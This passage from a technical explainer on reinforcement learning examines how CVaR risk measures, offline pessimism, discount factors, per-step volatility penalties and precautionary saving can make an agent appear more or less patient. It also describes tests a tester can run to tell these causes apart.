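After tails, the second flip has a CVaR of 0, so the agent takes the 5. Its return for the whole game is then 5 or 100, with a CVaR of 5. If it always flipped again, it would end with 0 only a quarter of the time. The worst 40% of outcomes would then be 25 percentage points of zeros and 15 of hundreds, for a CVaR of 37.5. The rule therefore doesn't produce the plan with the highest CVaR over the whole episode.

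It also departs from step-by-step CVaR, as a modified game shows. The sure 5 is now offered at the start, as an alternative to playing, and the second flip is compulsory after tails. The critic predicts the full distribution of the game, which has a CVaR of 37.5, so the agent plays. A step-by-step calculation first values the second flip at 0. The first flip then leads to either 100 or a flip worth 0, so it is also worth 0, and the sure 5 is better.

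Lim and Malik also measured the gap on a task with three choices in a row, each between a reward with mean 1 and spread 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and spread 0.4. With γ = 0.9, always taking the riskier reward maximised the CVaR of the whole episode when α was above about 0.63. For the last choice alone, the safer reward was better until α reached about 0.83. Between those levels, the agent is too cautious at the last choice, because good and bad luck partly cancel over several independent rewards and a rule that looks only ahead ignores the rewards already collected.

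In the video game Asterix, an agent that chose afresh did worse than a risk-neutral agent on both average return and CVaR after 30 million training steps with α = 0.25. Lim and Malik caution that longer training might change this.

### Keeping track of reward so far

The usual fix is to have the agent keep track of the reward it has collected. The agent sets the CVaR threshold b at the start and, after each reward r, replaces it with (b − r)/γ, the discounted total the remaining rewards must reach. It then picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall below that amount. In the first coin game, b is 100. After tails the agent still needs 100, and its expected shortfall is 50 if it flips again and 95 if it takes the 5, so it flips, as the best whole-episode plan requires.

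The idea of tracking gathered reward dates from 2011. Lim and Malik's version tracks the threshold but keeps only one predicted distribution for each situation and action, so they could justify it only where the best plan doesn't depend on past rewards. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) makes the tracked amount, called stock, part of the situation, and the critic learns a separate distribution for each amount. In the same year, Moghimi and Ku extended tracking to weighted mixtures of CVaR at several levels, and in 2026 Moghimi and colleagues extended it to non-exponential discounting.

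Tracking gathered reward also made learning harder, because in the 2011 scheme the learning signal arrives only at the end. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, 2026) instead reward the agent at every step for how much it has reduced the shortfall. They prove that exact updates then converge from any bounded starting predictions. Another method tracks a changing risk level instead of gathered reward, but it can return the wrong policy. Godbout and Durand give a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting level.

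Other developers adjust the policy directly to improve the CVaR of complete episodes, which *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* describes as the common practical approach. These policies usually take only the current state as input, so they cannot respond to past luck unless the state reveals it. A tester therefore needs to know which kind of agent they have.

### How past luck changes the choice

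An agent that tracks its rewards will treat the same offer differently depending on the rewards it has already received in the episode. Suppose γ is 0.8 and the agent can either flip a coin now for 60 or 0, or wait three steps for a sure 40, which is worth 20.5 after discounting. No other rewards remain.

| Still needed to reach the threshold | Expected shortfall if it flips | Shortfall if it waits | Choice |
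|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50 | 59.5 | flips |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | waits |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | indifferent |

As before, a CVaR agent maximises the mean when the threshold is out of reach and is indifferent once the threshold is secure. When it still needs 20 to reach the threshold, the sure payment is just enough, but tails would leave it below.

This helps reconcile two accounts of how good luck affects risk-taking. Lim and Malik remark that an agent can take more risk once it has collected a lot. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, found the opposite in a simulated walk past a lava pit. Their whole-episode CVaR agent took a riskier route at first and, after surviving it, kept further from the lava. Both can happen in the coin example, where good luck makes the agent more cautious if it reduces the amount needed from 80 to 20, but removes any reason for caution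 if it reduces the amount to 0.

The indifferent agent is the easiest to misread, because its choice may depend only on the order in which the program lists the actions. If "wait" comes first, the agent may wait every time and look very patient. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021) avoids this arbitrary choice by using expected value to choose among policies with the same optimal CVaR. With that tie-breaker, the agent in the third row changes its choice.

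### Mistaking caution for a changing horizon

A tester who assumes the agent is risk-neutral will explain these choices by discounting. When the agent flips, the tester will infer that 40γ³ is less than 30, so γ is below 0.909, and when it waits, that γ is above 0.909. The agent would seem to become more patient after moderately good luck, although its γ is 0.8 throughout.

Its apparent patience can also change when no reward arrives. Suppose the agent needs 20 and goes four steps without reward before it gets the offer. Dividing by γ at each step raises the amount needed to 20/0.8⁴ = 48.8. Flipping leaves an expected shortfall of 24.4 and waiting leaves 28.3, so the agent flips. If the offer had come before those four steps, the agent would have waited, so a tester could easily conclude that its horizon had shrunk.

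An agent that chooses the best CVaR again at each step can give the opposite impression. Gagne and Dayan consider a single reward of 1, with a 5% chance at every step that the episode ends before the reward arrives. Delay carries no other penalty. Applying CVaR at level 0.3 to this reward gives the following values.

| Steps until the reward | Chance that it arrives | CVaR at level 0.3 | γ inferred by a risk-neutral reading |
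|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Seven steps from the reward, the agent would give it up for even the smallest sure payment. The agent seems to grow more patient as it gets closer to the reward, because fewer chances of failure remain. Gagne and Dayan show that if CVaR is calculated step by step instead, the mistakenly inferred γ is the same at every distance, 0.83 at this α level and only 0.5 at α = 0.1.

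Switching to the mean removes the variation in both cases. The risk-neutral reading of the delayed reward becomes 0.95 at every distance, which is the chance of surviving a step. In the coin example, flipping is worth 30 and waiting 20.5 whatever the agent has gathered, so it always flips. If the agent's discounting had changed during the episode, the variation would remain after the switch. Where the agent has further choices ahead, the tester should retrain the critic on the mean before concluding that the discounting changed.

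An agent that tracks its rewards can also be tested more directly, because the tester can set the tracked amount by hand. Pires and colleagues used this input to make a single trained agent aim for different scores in the video game Pong. A tester can present the same offer at the same step and vary only the tracked amount. If the choice changes, past luck is affecting it. The tester can then fix the tracked amount and vary the step. With exponential discounting and no deadline near enough to matter, a CVaR agent should make the same choice each time, so a change would need another explanation.

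## Checking for pessimism learned from offline data

Swapping the choice rule doesn't reveal every kind of caution. If an agent learned from a fixed set of records, its critic may predict a low mean return for an action just because the records contain few examples of it. The agent will avoid that action under the mean rule too, and a tester may mistake this for patience. To find this cause, the tester has to change the training data.

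### Why offline training marks down rare actions

An agent that learns by trial and error can be optimistic because it tries the actions it overestimates and corrects the estimates. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an offline agent cannot test its estimates this way, so optimism leads it to choose actions with little data behind them and to fail in use. Actions that are rare in the data have the noisiest estimates, and the highest estimate in a long list is often too high by chance.

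Pessimism corrects for this by subtracting a penalty that grows with uncertainty. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the example of a medical treatment that may look effective in limited data but still be unproven or unsafe.

Pessimistic value iteration, a method from 2021, applies the penalty to plans with several steps. It works backwards from the end of the episode.

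1. For each action in each situation, it averages the recorded reward plus the value of the situation that followed.
2. It subtracts c/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data and c sets the strength of the pessimism. An action that never appears gets the lowest possible value.
3. It takes the highest result as the value of the situation and moves back one step.

The penalty includes a square root because the error in an average of n observations typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Four times as much data therefore halves the penalty. In this form, the penalty doesn't depend on how much the rewards vary, so an action that gave a reward of 12 on each of four tries gets the same penalty as one that gave 0 twice and 24 twice.

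### How data density alone changes the choice

Suppose c = 10 and the agent does not discount. It can take a reward of 12 now, which appears 4 times in the data, or follow a three-step route to a reward of 8.

| Option | Sightings of each step | Total penalty | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 now | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 after three steps | 2,500 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 7.4 |
| 8 after three steps | 100 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 5 |

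The agent waits if it has seen each step 2,500 times but takes the 12 if it has seen each step only 100 times, and the switch comes at 900. One more sighting of the 12 would also change the first choice from waiting to taking the 12, which is worth 7.5 at five sightings.

The payoffs and their timing are the same in both cases, and only the number of records differs. An observer who sees the agent give up 12 for a later 8 might mistake the effect of this difference for the pursuit of a reward further on.

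Sparse data can also make the agent look impatient. Suppose the 12 is replaced with a reward of 6 that appears 2,500 times, so the agent values it at 5.8. If each of the three steps towards the 8 appears only 100 times, the agent takes the 6. An observer who assumed the agent was risk-neutral would infer that 8γ³ is less than 6, so γ is below 0.91, although the agent does not discount. When each step appears n times, a route of k steps loses kc/√n, so every step of delay lowers the route's value by the same amount.

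### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues showed in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) how strongly pessimism can shape behaviour. They kept the recorded actions but replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents in total.

The experiments used five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, and IQL and CQL are popular in practice. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts actions from past data and a target return, and has no pessimism setting. The tasks included 15 datasets of simulated walking and running from the D4RL benchmark, where scores range roughly from 0 to 100. These are some of the results for ATAC.

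| Task and data | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium skill | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium skill | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, mixed policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

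The hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for staying upright and moving forward. An agent trained on negated rewards should make it fall as soon as possible, yet on the medium-skill data that agent outperformed the one trained on the true reward.

Pessimism and the way people collect data together explain these results. Recordings of the hopper and the walker stop when the robot falls, so the longest recordings show the best behaviour, and an agent that tries to stay within the data has to stay upright. All half-cheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so staying within the data does not favour good running, and training with the wrong rewards hurt performance. An agent can stay within the mixed hopper data in many ways, some of them poor, so the true reward mattered there too.

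Results on 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark depended heavily on the algorithm. ATAC succeeded at inserting a peg 82% of the time with true rewards and 92% with negated ones, compared with 58% for imitation. CQL's success rate at opening a door fell from 82% with true rewards to 0% with negated ones.

Li and colleagues deleted the recorded falls from the hopper and walker data whenever they used wrong rewards. On hopper data from random actions, ATAC stayed up for an average of 79 steps with the original data and 959 with negated rewards. With the true rewards and the falls deleted, it stayed up for 567, so the deletion explains much of the gain. On medium-skill walker data, CQL's score dropped from 81.4 to 2.0 with zero rewards. The deletion explains this drop too, because CQL scored only 2.1 with true rewards once the falls were deleted.

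They also chose the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, based on the score in the real task, so the agents trained on wrong rewards had some indirect help from the true reward.

In a further experiment, they deleted every unsafe step from 16 safety datasets and trained ATAC and PSPI without any safety penalty. ATAC met the benchmark's safety limit on 9 of the 16. It failed badly on the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, where other methods also did poorly. So gaps in the data can be enough to make an agent avoid a hazard.

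### Why pessimism looks far ahead

In a small grid that illustrates the mechanism, the agent has 20 steps to reach a key. The key gives a reward of 1, lava gives −1, and any other action gives −0.01. The data contain 100 copies of the best route and 400 copies of a route that ends at the lava. An agent that imitates the data follows the more common route and scores −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration reaches the key and gets the best possible score, 0.92, whether the rewards in the data are true, zero, random or negated.

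With negated rewards, the lava gives a reward of 1 and the key gives −1. The agent avoids the lava and walks to the key, for a labelled return of −0.92. The recordings stop at the lava, so the algorithm gives the unrecorded future there a value of −2 or less, which outweighs the reward of 1. In this grid, where actions are deterministic, the low starting value is enough to cause this behaviour without the c/√n penalty.

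Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm acts as if it were constrained to stay almost entirely within the data while collecting as much labelled reward as it can.

1. Consider all the reward functions that agree with the labels on recorded actions. They can differ in what they assign to unrecorded ones.
2. A pessimistic algorithm produces a policy that does nearly as well under each of these functions as any policy that stays within the data.
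3. One of the functions subtracts a large penalty for every unrecorded action. In a 20-step episode with labelled rewards between −1 and 1, two policies can differ by at most 40, so a penalty of 41 outweighs anything the agent could gain by leaving.
4. To do well under that function, the policy must avoid unrecorded actions over the whole episode.

The result requires that some policy can stay within the data and that the data cover the best policy's actions. Any remaining chance of leaving the data shrinks as the dataset grows and the pessimism gets stronger.

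Step 4 makes the agent look ahead. It will avoid a familiar action now if that action leads, ten steps later, to a situation with no records. The imitator in the grid doesn't look ahead, so it follows a well-recorded path to where the recordings stop. The pessimistic agent gives up reward and plans many steps ahead, but it is not waiting for a later reward. The situations outside the data also need not be dangerous, unlike running out of energy in an environment where that ends the episode.

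This foresight still depends on the discount factor, γ. A penalty ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and 0.1% at γ = 0.5. If a developer lowers γ and the refusal disappears, the agent may have been refusing because it expected a later penalty for going beyond its data.

### When pessimism passes for impatience

A year earlier, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had found a form of pessimism that makes an agent act as if it cared less about the future. Suppose the agent has estimated how its actions change the world but does not fully trust the estimate. It allows for a chance ε at every step that it will land somewhere else, and it plans for the worst place it could land. The value of an action is then

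value = reward + γ(1 − ε) × expected next value + γε × worst next value

The last term is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which one the agent prefers. Without that term, the formula is the one for an agent that trusts its estimate and has a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ. By the lemma, the two agents' values differ only by a constant.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the effective discount factor is 0.9405. By the measure 1/(1 − γ), the agent's horizon falls from 100 steps to 17. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 10 now or 20 after twenty steps, no other rewards are available, and the worst outcome is 0. Without pessimism, the later reward is worth 16.4 and the agent waits. With pessimism, the agent plans as if it had only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of reaching the later reward, which is then worth 5.9, so it takes the 10. An observer who assumes the agent is planning without pessimism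 will conclude that γ is below 0.966.

No set of choices can distinguish this agent from one with γ = 0.9405, because both rank all options the same way. This equivalence holds only if ε is the same everywhere. A count-based penalty varies between actions, so the agent in the grid can avoid one route yet follow a longer one. Pessimism makes an agent look patient when the immediate option is the unfamiliar one, and impatient when uncertainty builds up on the way to a later reward.

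The equivalence also works in the other direction, so developers can lower γ as a safeguard against poor data. Hu and colleagues tested this on D4RL with an algorithm whose only other protection was an ensemble of value estimates. On expert data for a robot hand that turns a pen, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score from 3.6 to 97.1. In another test, they added 100 noisy recordings of the hopper to 50 medium-skill ones. The TD3+BC algorithm's score fell from 52.5 to 1.5 at γ = 0.99, but only from 51.0 to 46.3 at γ = 0.95. Each score is an average of only three runs, though the differences are large.

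A low γ in the training code is therefore weak evidence that the developer wanted a short-sighted agent. Lowering γ also differs from imitation, since it helped on a half-cheetah task where pure imitation scored 0. But it affects all actions equally, and Hu and colleagues left finer control to later work. *AdaGamma* (2026) studies discount factors that depend on the agent's state. If an agent is trained with these, a tester would need to estimate its patience separately in different situations.

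### Offline agents since 2025

Later work supports, within limits, the view that the data can matter more than the reward. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trained a controller called PAINT on recorded data with reward labels from patients, and then negated some or all of the labels. Performance dropped significantly only when all of them were negated. The paper suggests pessimism as a possible cause but does not test it. The drop also fits the earlier finding that wrong rewards do harm when staying within the data does not guarantee good behaviour.

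Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, show that where an agent is pessimistic can matter more than how pessimistic it is. They trained a simulated robot arm at four positions, a quarter-turn apart, and tested it at other angles. When the pessimism was the same across equivalent positions, performance stayed close to the best possible, even with errors ten times the maximum return. When it differed between them, performance fell as the pessimism grew. Their proofs assume infinitely wide neural networks, but the experiment used ordinary ones. In offline training, the pattern of pessimism comes from the pattern of the data, so a tester can't tell which actions the agent will avoid from the amount of pessimism set in the code.

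*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can learn offline without this kind of pessimism. Its example is a choice between two slot machines. The data show that one machine pays a reward of 1 on half of its plays, and contain nothing about the other. An agent with a large enough uncertainty penalty always plays the known machine. A Bayesian agent, which averages over the possibilities that fit the data, tries the unknown machine and then settles on the better one. The Bayesian agent earns slightly less than the penalized agent if the unknown machine is worse, and more if that machine is better.

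The full algorithm, NEUBAY, matched leading pessimistic methods across 33 datasets and set new records on 7. It also weakens the case for lowering γ, because simulating more steps reduces overestimation without changing γ. Offline agents overestimate returns mainly because they rely on a learned guess of the rewards that follow the steps they simulate. At γ = 0.99, that guess has a weight of 0.99 after one simulated step, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. NEUBAY routinely simulates 64 to 512 steps, whereas most earlier methods kept simulations short as a precaution. The agent's horizon still extends beyond the simulation, because the learned guess covers all later rewards.

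An agent can also refuse unfamiliar actions when its code contains no uncertainty penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that such an agent can learn efficiently if training charges it for departing from a reference policy, though adding pessimism still improves the guarantee. The charge produces a policy that picks each action in proportion to

reference probability × e^(η × value)

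A small η keeps the agent close to the reference policy. Suppose the agent correctly values two options at 12 and 8, the reference policy picks the 12 only 1% of the time, and η is 0.5. The agent then picks the 12 about 7% of the time. A tester who found no pessimism term in the code would need another explanation for why the agent picks the 8 the other 93% of the time.

### Retraining with uninformative rewards

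Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a standard test to distinguish between what an agent learned from rewards and what it learned from the shape of the data. The choice of wrong reward matters when the test is applied to a single refusal. The table applies each wrong reward to the example in which the agent gives up 12 now for a well-recorded 8 after three steps, and also shows what the agent would do without the penalty.

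| Training rewards | Value of taking it now | Value of waiting | Choice | Choice without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 7 | 7.4 | waits | takes it |
| Zero | −5 | −0.6 | waits | indifferent |
| Random, average 0.5 per step | −4.5 | 0.9 | waits | waits |
| Negated | −17 | −8.6 | waits | waits |

The tester should use zero rewards, because only they isolate the penalty here. An agent without any pessimism would wait under random rewards between 0 and 1, because the longer route collects more of them, and under negated rewards, because the larger reward becomes the larger loss. The agent should break ties at random, so that an indifferent agent does not look like one that prefers to wait.

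If the retrained agent still refuses, the data and the training method favour waiting even when the rewards don't. This doesn't prove that they caused the original refusal. If the later reward had been 13, the agent would have waited with or without the penalty. If the retrained agent is indifferent or accepts, thin coverage of the refused action is a poor explanation for the original refusal, and the tester should look at the payoffs, their spread and their timing.

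The comparison is fair only if both agents learn from the same records with the same strength of pessimism. If the tester deletes the ends of failed episodes for the zero-reward agent, the tester must also delete them for the agent with true rewards. Otherwise the comparison may show a false collapse like that of CQL on the walker.

### Adding data on the refused action

The tester can check whether thin coverage decided the choice by adding records of the refused action while keeping the rewards the same. With 100 records instead of 4, the agent values the payoff of 12 at 11 after the penalty, and takes it over the 7.4. The payoffs and the delay haven't changed, so thin coverage must have tipped the original choice. If the agent still refuses, something else is enough to cause the refusal, although a penalty may also have favored refusing.

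New records can change the estimated mean as well as the count. Four sightings that averaged 12 may have been unusually high, and if the true average is 7, more data will give the agent a good reason to keep refusing. The tester should therefore check that the estimated mean stays at 12. More data can also make an agent that maximises CVaR more cautious, as in the driving simulation where an agent chose the detour only once the crash probability was well established.

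Repeating each of the four existing records so that it appears 25 times avoids both problems. The payoffs stay the same while the count rises to 100, so a count-based penalty falls from 5 to 1. This tests the penalty but gives the agent no new information, so the retrained agent is suitable only for testing. If the algorithm measures uncertainty another way, such as by disagreement among several models, the effect of copying is harder to predict.

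The added records must also continue past the refused action to the end of the episode, or the agent will still have an incentive to stay within the data. In the grid, the route to the lava was four times as common in the data as the route to the key, but the agent still avoided it because every recording of that route stopped at the lava. Adding another thousand copies of those recordings would have made no difference.

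The same check can detect false impatience. In the analysis by Hu and colleagues, the appropriate ε shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the dataset size. With four times as much data, an ε of 0.05 becomes about 0.025, and the apparent horizon grows from 17 steps to 29. Extra data will not lengthen the horizon in this way if the agent's heavy discounting is a real preference, or if the developer set a low γ by hand.

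A tester who cannot retrain the agent may be able to compare its choices in equivalent situations. Suppose the reward of 12 is available on the left of a symmetrical room, where the data contain 4 sightings of it, and on the right, where they contain 100. A count-based agent values it at 7 on the left and 11 on the right, so it refuses it on the left and accepts it on the right. An agent that is patient or averse to spread would make the same choice on both sides. Seeing the same choice on both sides is less informative than seeing different ones, because a neural network may carry over what it learned on one side to the other.

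### Comparing with plain imitation

An agent can be insensitive to rewards without being pessimistic. The decision transformer has no pessimism setting, yet on medium-skill hopper data it scored between 62.4 and 63.5 under all four kinds of reward. It largely reproduces behaviour from the data. Training an imitator on the same data shows how much of a refusal copying alone can explain.

If the imitator accepts the reward and the zero-reward agent refuses it, copying doesn't explain the refusal. The agent is probably avoiding a later gap in the data, as in the grid, where the imitator walked into the lava. If both refuse, it is hard to tell whether the agent is copying the data or avoiding a gap in it. On medium-skill half-cheetah data, for example, ATAC scored 43.1 with zero rewards and the imitator scored 42.2.

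If the imitator refuses but the zero-reward agent is indifferent or accepts, the imitator's refusal only reflects what the records contain. The offline agent's own refusal then depends on the rewards, and the tester can next vary the spread and timing of those rewards.

When copying explains the agent's refusal, the remaining question is why whoever produced the records refused. A human driver may have declined a shortcut for fear of a crash, or to save fuel for a later trip. An agent that copies the driver will decline it too, without having either reason.

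## Recognising waiting and saving caused by uncertainty

Some agents really do wait: they delay a gamble because discounting shrinks its variance, or they postpone a reward or build up a reserve because the future is uncertain. Most of the agents discussed so far only seemed to wait, because they were avoiding a gamble or staying within their training data. To recognise waiting caused by uncertainty, a tester removes the uncertainty and sees whether the waiting stops.

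### Waiting beside the goal

Trading firms care about when profits and losses arrive as well as about the total. For such cases, Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, penalise the unpredictability of each step's reward:

value = expected return − λ × (sum of the variances of the rewards at each step)

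The formula calculates the variance at each step across the episodes still running, and weights it by the share of episodes that reach that step and by any discounting.

An agent with this objective may postpone reward even when the return is certain. In a two-step example from the paper, the agent picks a number a. Its first reward is random, with mean a and spread a, and its second reward is 1 minus the first. The return is always 1, so an agent that applies a risk measure to the return is indifferent to a. The step-by-step penalty is 2λa², so the agent picks a = 0 and gets nothing now and 1 later. If it picked a = 1, it would expect 1 now and 0 later. The agent doesn't discount, so it waits only because the later reward is more predictable.

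The same penalty can also make an agent act sooner. In a simulated sale of a million shares over five days, selling quickly lowers the price and selling slowly exposes the seller to market swings. A risk-neutral agent sells the same amount every day, and an extremely risk-averse one sells everything in the first step. Under an older penalty from 2020, which also penalises differences between steps, the agent never sells everything at once, because that would concentrate the loss in one step.

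The paper reports a strange result on a small grid. The agent can move in eight directions, but 8% of the time a random move replaces the one it chose. Each step gives a reward of −1, the goal gives 35, and several red cells give −35. Reaching the goal or a red cell ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 35 steps, and rewards are not discounted. An almost risk-neutral agent takes a narrow corridor between red cells and reaches the goal at step four if no random move interferes. Agents of intermediate risk aversion take the same dangerous corridor but then wait beside the goal for two extra steps, losing 1 on each, and enter it at step six.

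Cacciamani and colleagues think the likely cause is that random moves delay some episodes. As a simplified example, suppose the agent is beside the goal in time to enter it at step four in 70% of episodes, and can reach it only at step six in the rest, with no further random moves.

| Plan | Mean reward from step four on | Sum of variances | Value at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the 35 as soon as possible | 34.4 | 272 | 31.7 |
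| Always take it at step six | 33 | 0 | 33 |

If the agent takes the 35 whenever it can, its reward at step four is either 35 or −1. If it always waits, every step's reward is known in advance. Waiting is better when λ is above about 0.005. But always waiting gives a total of 33, while taking the 35 when possible gives either 35 or 33, so waiting never improves the total. An entropic or CVaR agent that measures risk on the return therefore gains nothing by waiting, and neither does a patient, risk-neutral agent.

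At high risk aversion, the agent heads straight into a red cell. Even if it avoided the red cells for all 35 steps, it would lose about 35, and more in unlucky episodes, so it takes the loss immediately. An observer might see this as extreme impatience or a fault.

### Repairs that left some of the waiting

Variance also penalises surprisingly large rewards, so Cacciamani and colleagues first softened the penalty on those. The new penalty is equivalent to letting the agent disregard part of a reward. Some agents then took a longer, safer route, but others still made two unnecessary moves before the goal or went back and forth beside it. The simplified example may explain this behaviour. At λ = 0.1, an agent that takes the reward of 35 as soon as possible does best to count it as only 15.7. That plan is then worth 15.0, still far below the 33 from waiting.

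They next applied exponential utility to each step's reward, so that a larger reward always counts for more. The back-and-forth moves disappeared, but at one intermediate setting the agent still took the unnecessary steps. In the simplified example, this agent waits when its risk coefficient β is above about 0.01.

Another idea was to let the agent take the reward early and save part of it to count at a later step. Cacciamani and colleagues could not compute the best plan exactly with this option. Their neural-network method could handle it, but has trouble finding the odd waiting moves even when the agent cannot save, so they could not use it to test whether saving removes those moves. A trained network that goes straight to the goal may therefore still have an objective that favours waiting.

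To check for this cause, the tester should remove the random moves and retrain the agent. Every step's reward is then predictable, the penalty is zero, and the best plan is to take the 35 at step four. Switching off the random moves without retraining is not enough, because the agent learned its plan with them on. The paths in the paper come from runs without random moves, and the agents still wait.

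### Saving for an uncertain income

Precautionary saving, which people do because their future income is uncertain, is a sensible way of holding back. Leland's *Saving and Uncertainty* (1968) gave the classic analysis, and Sandmo published a closely related one in 1970.

Suppose someone has an income of 100 now and 100 later, earns no interest and does not discount the future. The value of spending c in a period is ln c, so each extra unit adds about 1/c, which falls as spending rises. If both incomes are certain, the best plan is to save nothing.

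Now replace the later income with an even chance of 50 or 150. The mean is still 100, but an extra unit later is worth (1/50 + 1/150)/2 = 0.0133 on average, compared with 0.01 now. The person should save until the two are equal:

1/(100 − s) = ½ [1/(50 + s) + 1/(150 + s)]

This simplifies to s² + 100s − 1,250 = 0, so s is about 11.2. The person spends 88.8 now and 61.2 or 161.2 later.

An observer who replaced the later income with its mean would have trouble explaining the saving. To save 11.2 out of a steady income of 100, the person would need a γ of 111.2/88.8 = 1.25, as if they cared more about the future than the present.

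A reserve is poor evidence of a high γ, because even an impatient person may save when later income is uncertain. With γ = 0.9, the same person saves 7.0 when the later income is uncertain, but would borrow 5.3 if it were a sure 100. Saving stops only when γ falls to 0.75. *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* (1997) describes impatient consumers who keep a reserve because they face substantial income uncertainty.

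### Why risk aversion is not enough

Some risk-averse people would save nothing here. Suppose someone values spending c at 400c − c², which rises until c reaches 200. For this person, the even chance of 50 or 150 has a certainty equivalent of 88.2, close to the 86.6 of the person with logarithmic utility. But an extra unit is worth 400 − 2c, which falls in a straight line as c rises. It is worth 300 when income is 50 and 100 when income is 150. The average is 200, the same as an extra unit is worth now, so this person has no reason to save.

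Uncertainty causes saving only if the value of an extra unit rises faster as spending falls, so that the bad case matters more than the good one. This means the third derivative of utility must be positive. In 1990, Kimball named this property prudence and measured it by −u‴/u″, where u″ and u‴ are the second and third derivatives of utility. For logarithmic utility, this measure is 2/c, where c is spending, so it is 0.02 when spending is 100.

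Prudence gives a quick estimate of saving. For small risks, an uncertain income leads to about as much saving as a sure loss equal to half the income's variance multiplied by prudence. The variance here is 2,500, so the equivalent loss is 25. Someone with 100 now and a sure 75 later would save 12.5 to even out their spending, which is close to the exact figure of 11.2.

The utility function in this example sets both the dislike of risk and the wish for even spending over time. *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities* separates these preferences and shows that both affect the strength of the motive to save. Suppose the person first reduces the later gamble to its certainty equivalent and then divides spending between the periods using logarithmic utility. A person who is neutral towards risk saves nothing, and one who counts only the worst outcome saves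 25. Both have the same attitude to time, so the difference in saving comes entirely from their attitudes to risk.

*Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?* (Ventura and Horioka, 2025) describes two cases in which people without prudence still save. In one, the only risk is a possible loss. A person with quadratic utility (100c − c²) and an income of 20 in each period faces an even chance of losing all the later income. This person saves 5 because the possible loss lowers the mean later income to 10. The spread in later income doesn't affect the amount saved, since the person would also save 5 if the later income were a sure 10.

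In the other case, the person's later income is equally likely to be 4 + ε or 4 − ε, and the person can trade two assets. One pays 1 for certain, and the other pays 1 only if that income is high and costs half as much. The person buys ε units of the safe asset and pays for them by selling 2ε units of the other. The person then spends 4 now and 4 later, whether income is high or low. Ventura and Horioka call the purchase precautionary saving, but the person gives up nothing today, so it is insurance rather than deferral. A tester should therefore measure how much reward an agent gives up, as well as how large a reserve it holds.

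Ventura and Horioka also cite a 1987 result that risk-averse people save even without prudence if they give extra weight to bad outcomes when making decisions. CVaR does this. At level 0.8, the later income of 50 gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the average falls from 100 to 87.5. If the person with utility 400c − c² applies this CVaR to the value of later spending, they save 6.25.

None of this applies to an agent that maximises CVaR or entropic risk of an undiscounted return, because moving reward from one step to another does not change the sum. In the income example, the total is 150 or 250 however much the agent saves. The agent has a precautionary motive only if an extra unit is worth more at some steps than at others, for example when its battery is low.

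### Replacing the uncertain income with its mean

To check for precautionary saving, the tester replaces the uncertain later income with a sure payment equal to its mean. The saving of 11.2 in the logarithmic example then falls to 0. In Ventura and Horioka's example of a possible loss, the person still saves 5, because they are preparing for a lower average income.

*How Important is Precautionary Saving?* (1998) made a similar comparison for American households by simulating how much wealth they would hold if they all faced as little income uncertainty as the lowest-uncertainty group. It attributed 39–46% of their wealth to differences in uncertainty. This estimate depends on a model of household saving, whereas a tester can often change an agent's environment directly.

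The tester must also be clear about which risk to remove. So far the savings themselves were safe. If instead the agent has 100 now and no later income, its savings might be equally likely to lose or gain half their value. Without this risk, the agent saves 50 whether its utility is logarithmic, √c or −1/c. With the risk, it still saves 50 if its utility is logarithmic. With utility √c it saves 48.3, so the risk makes it look less patient. With utility −1/c, which penalises low spending more heavily, it saves 53.6.

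### Caution that protects later rewards

An agent can also be cautious without any dislike of risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximise expected reward but must stop when a budget runs out. Rewards are added to the budget and losses are taken from it. If a loss is larger than the budget, the agent loses only what it has, and the episode ends.

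This rule gives the agent a reason to be cautious, because it loses all later rewards if it is ruined. But the agent can't lose more than its budget, so it also has a reason to gamble when the budget is small.

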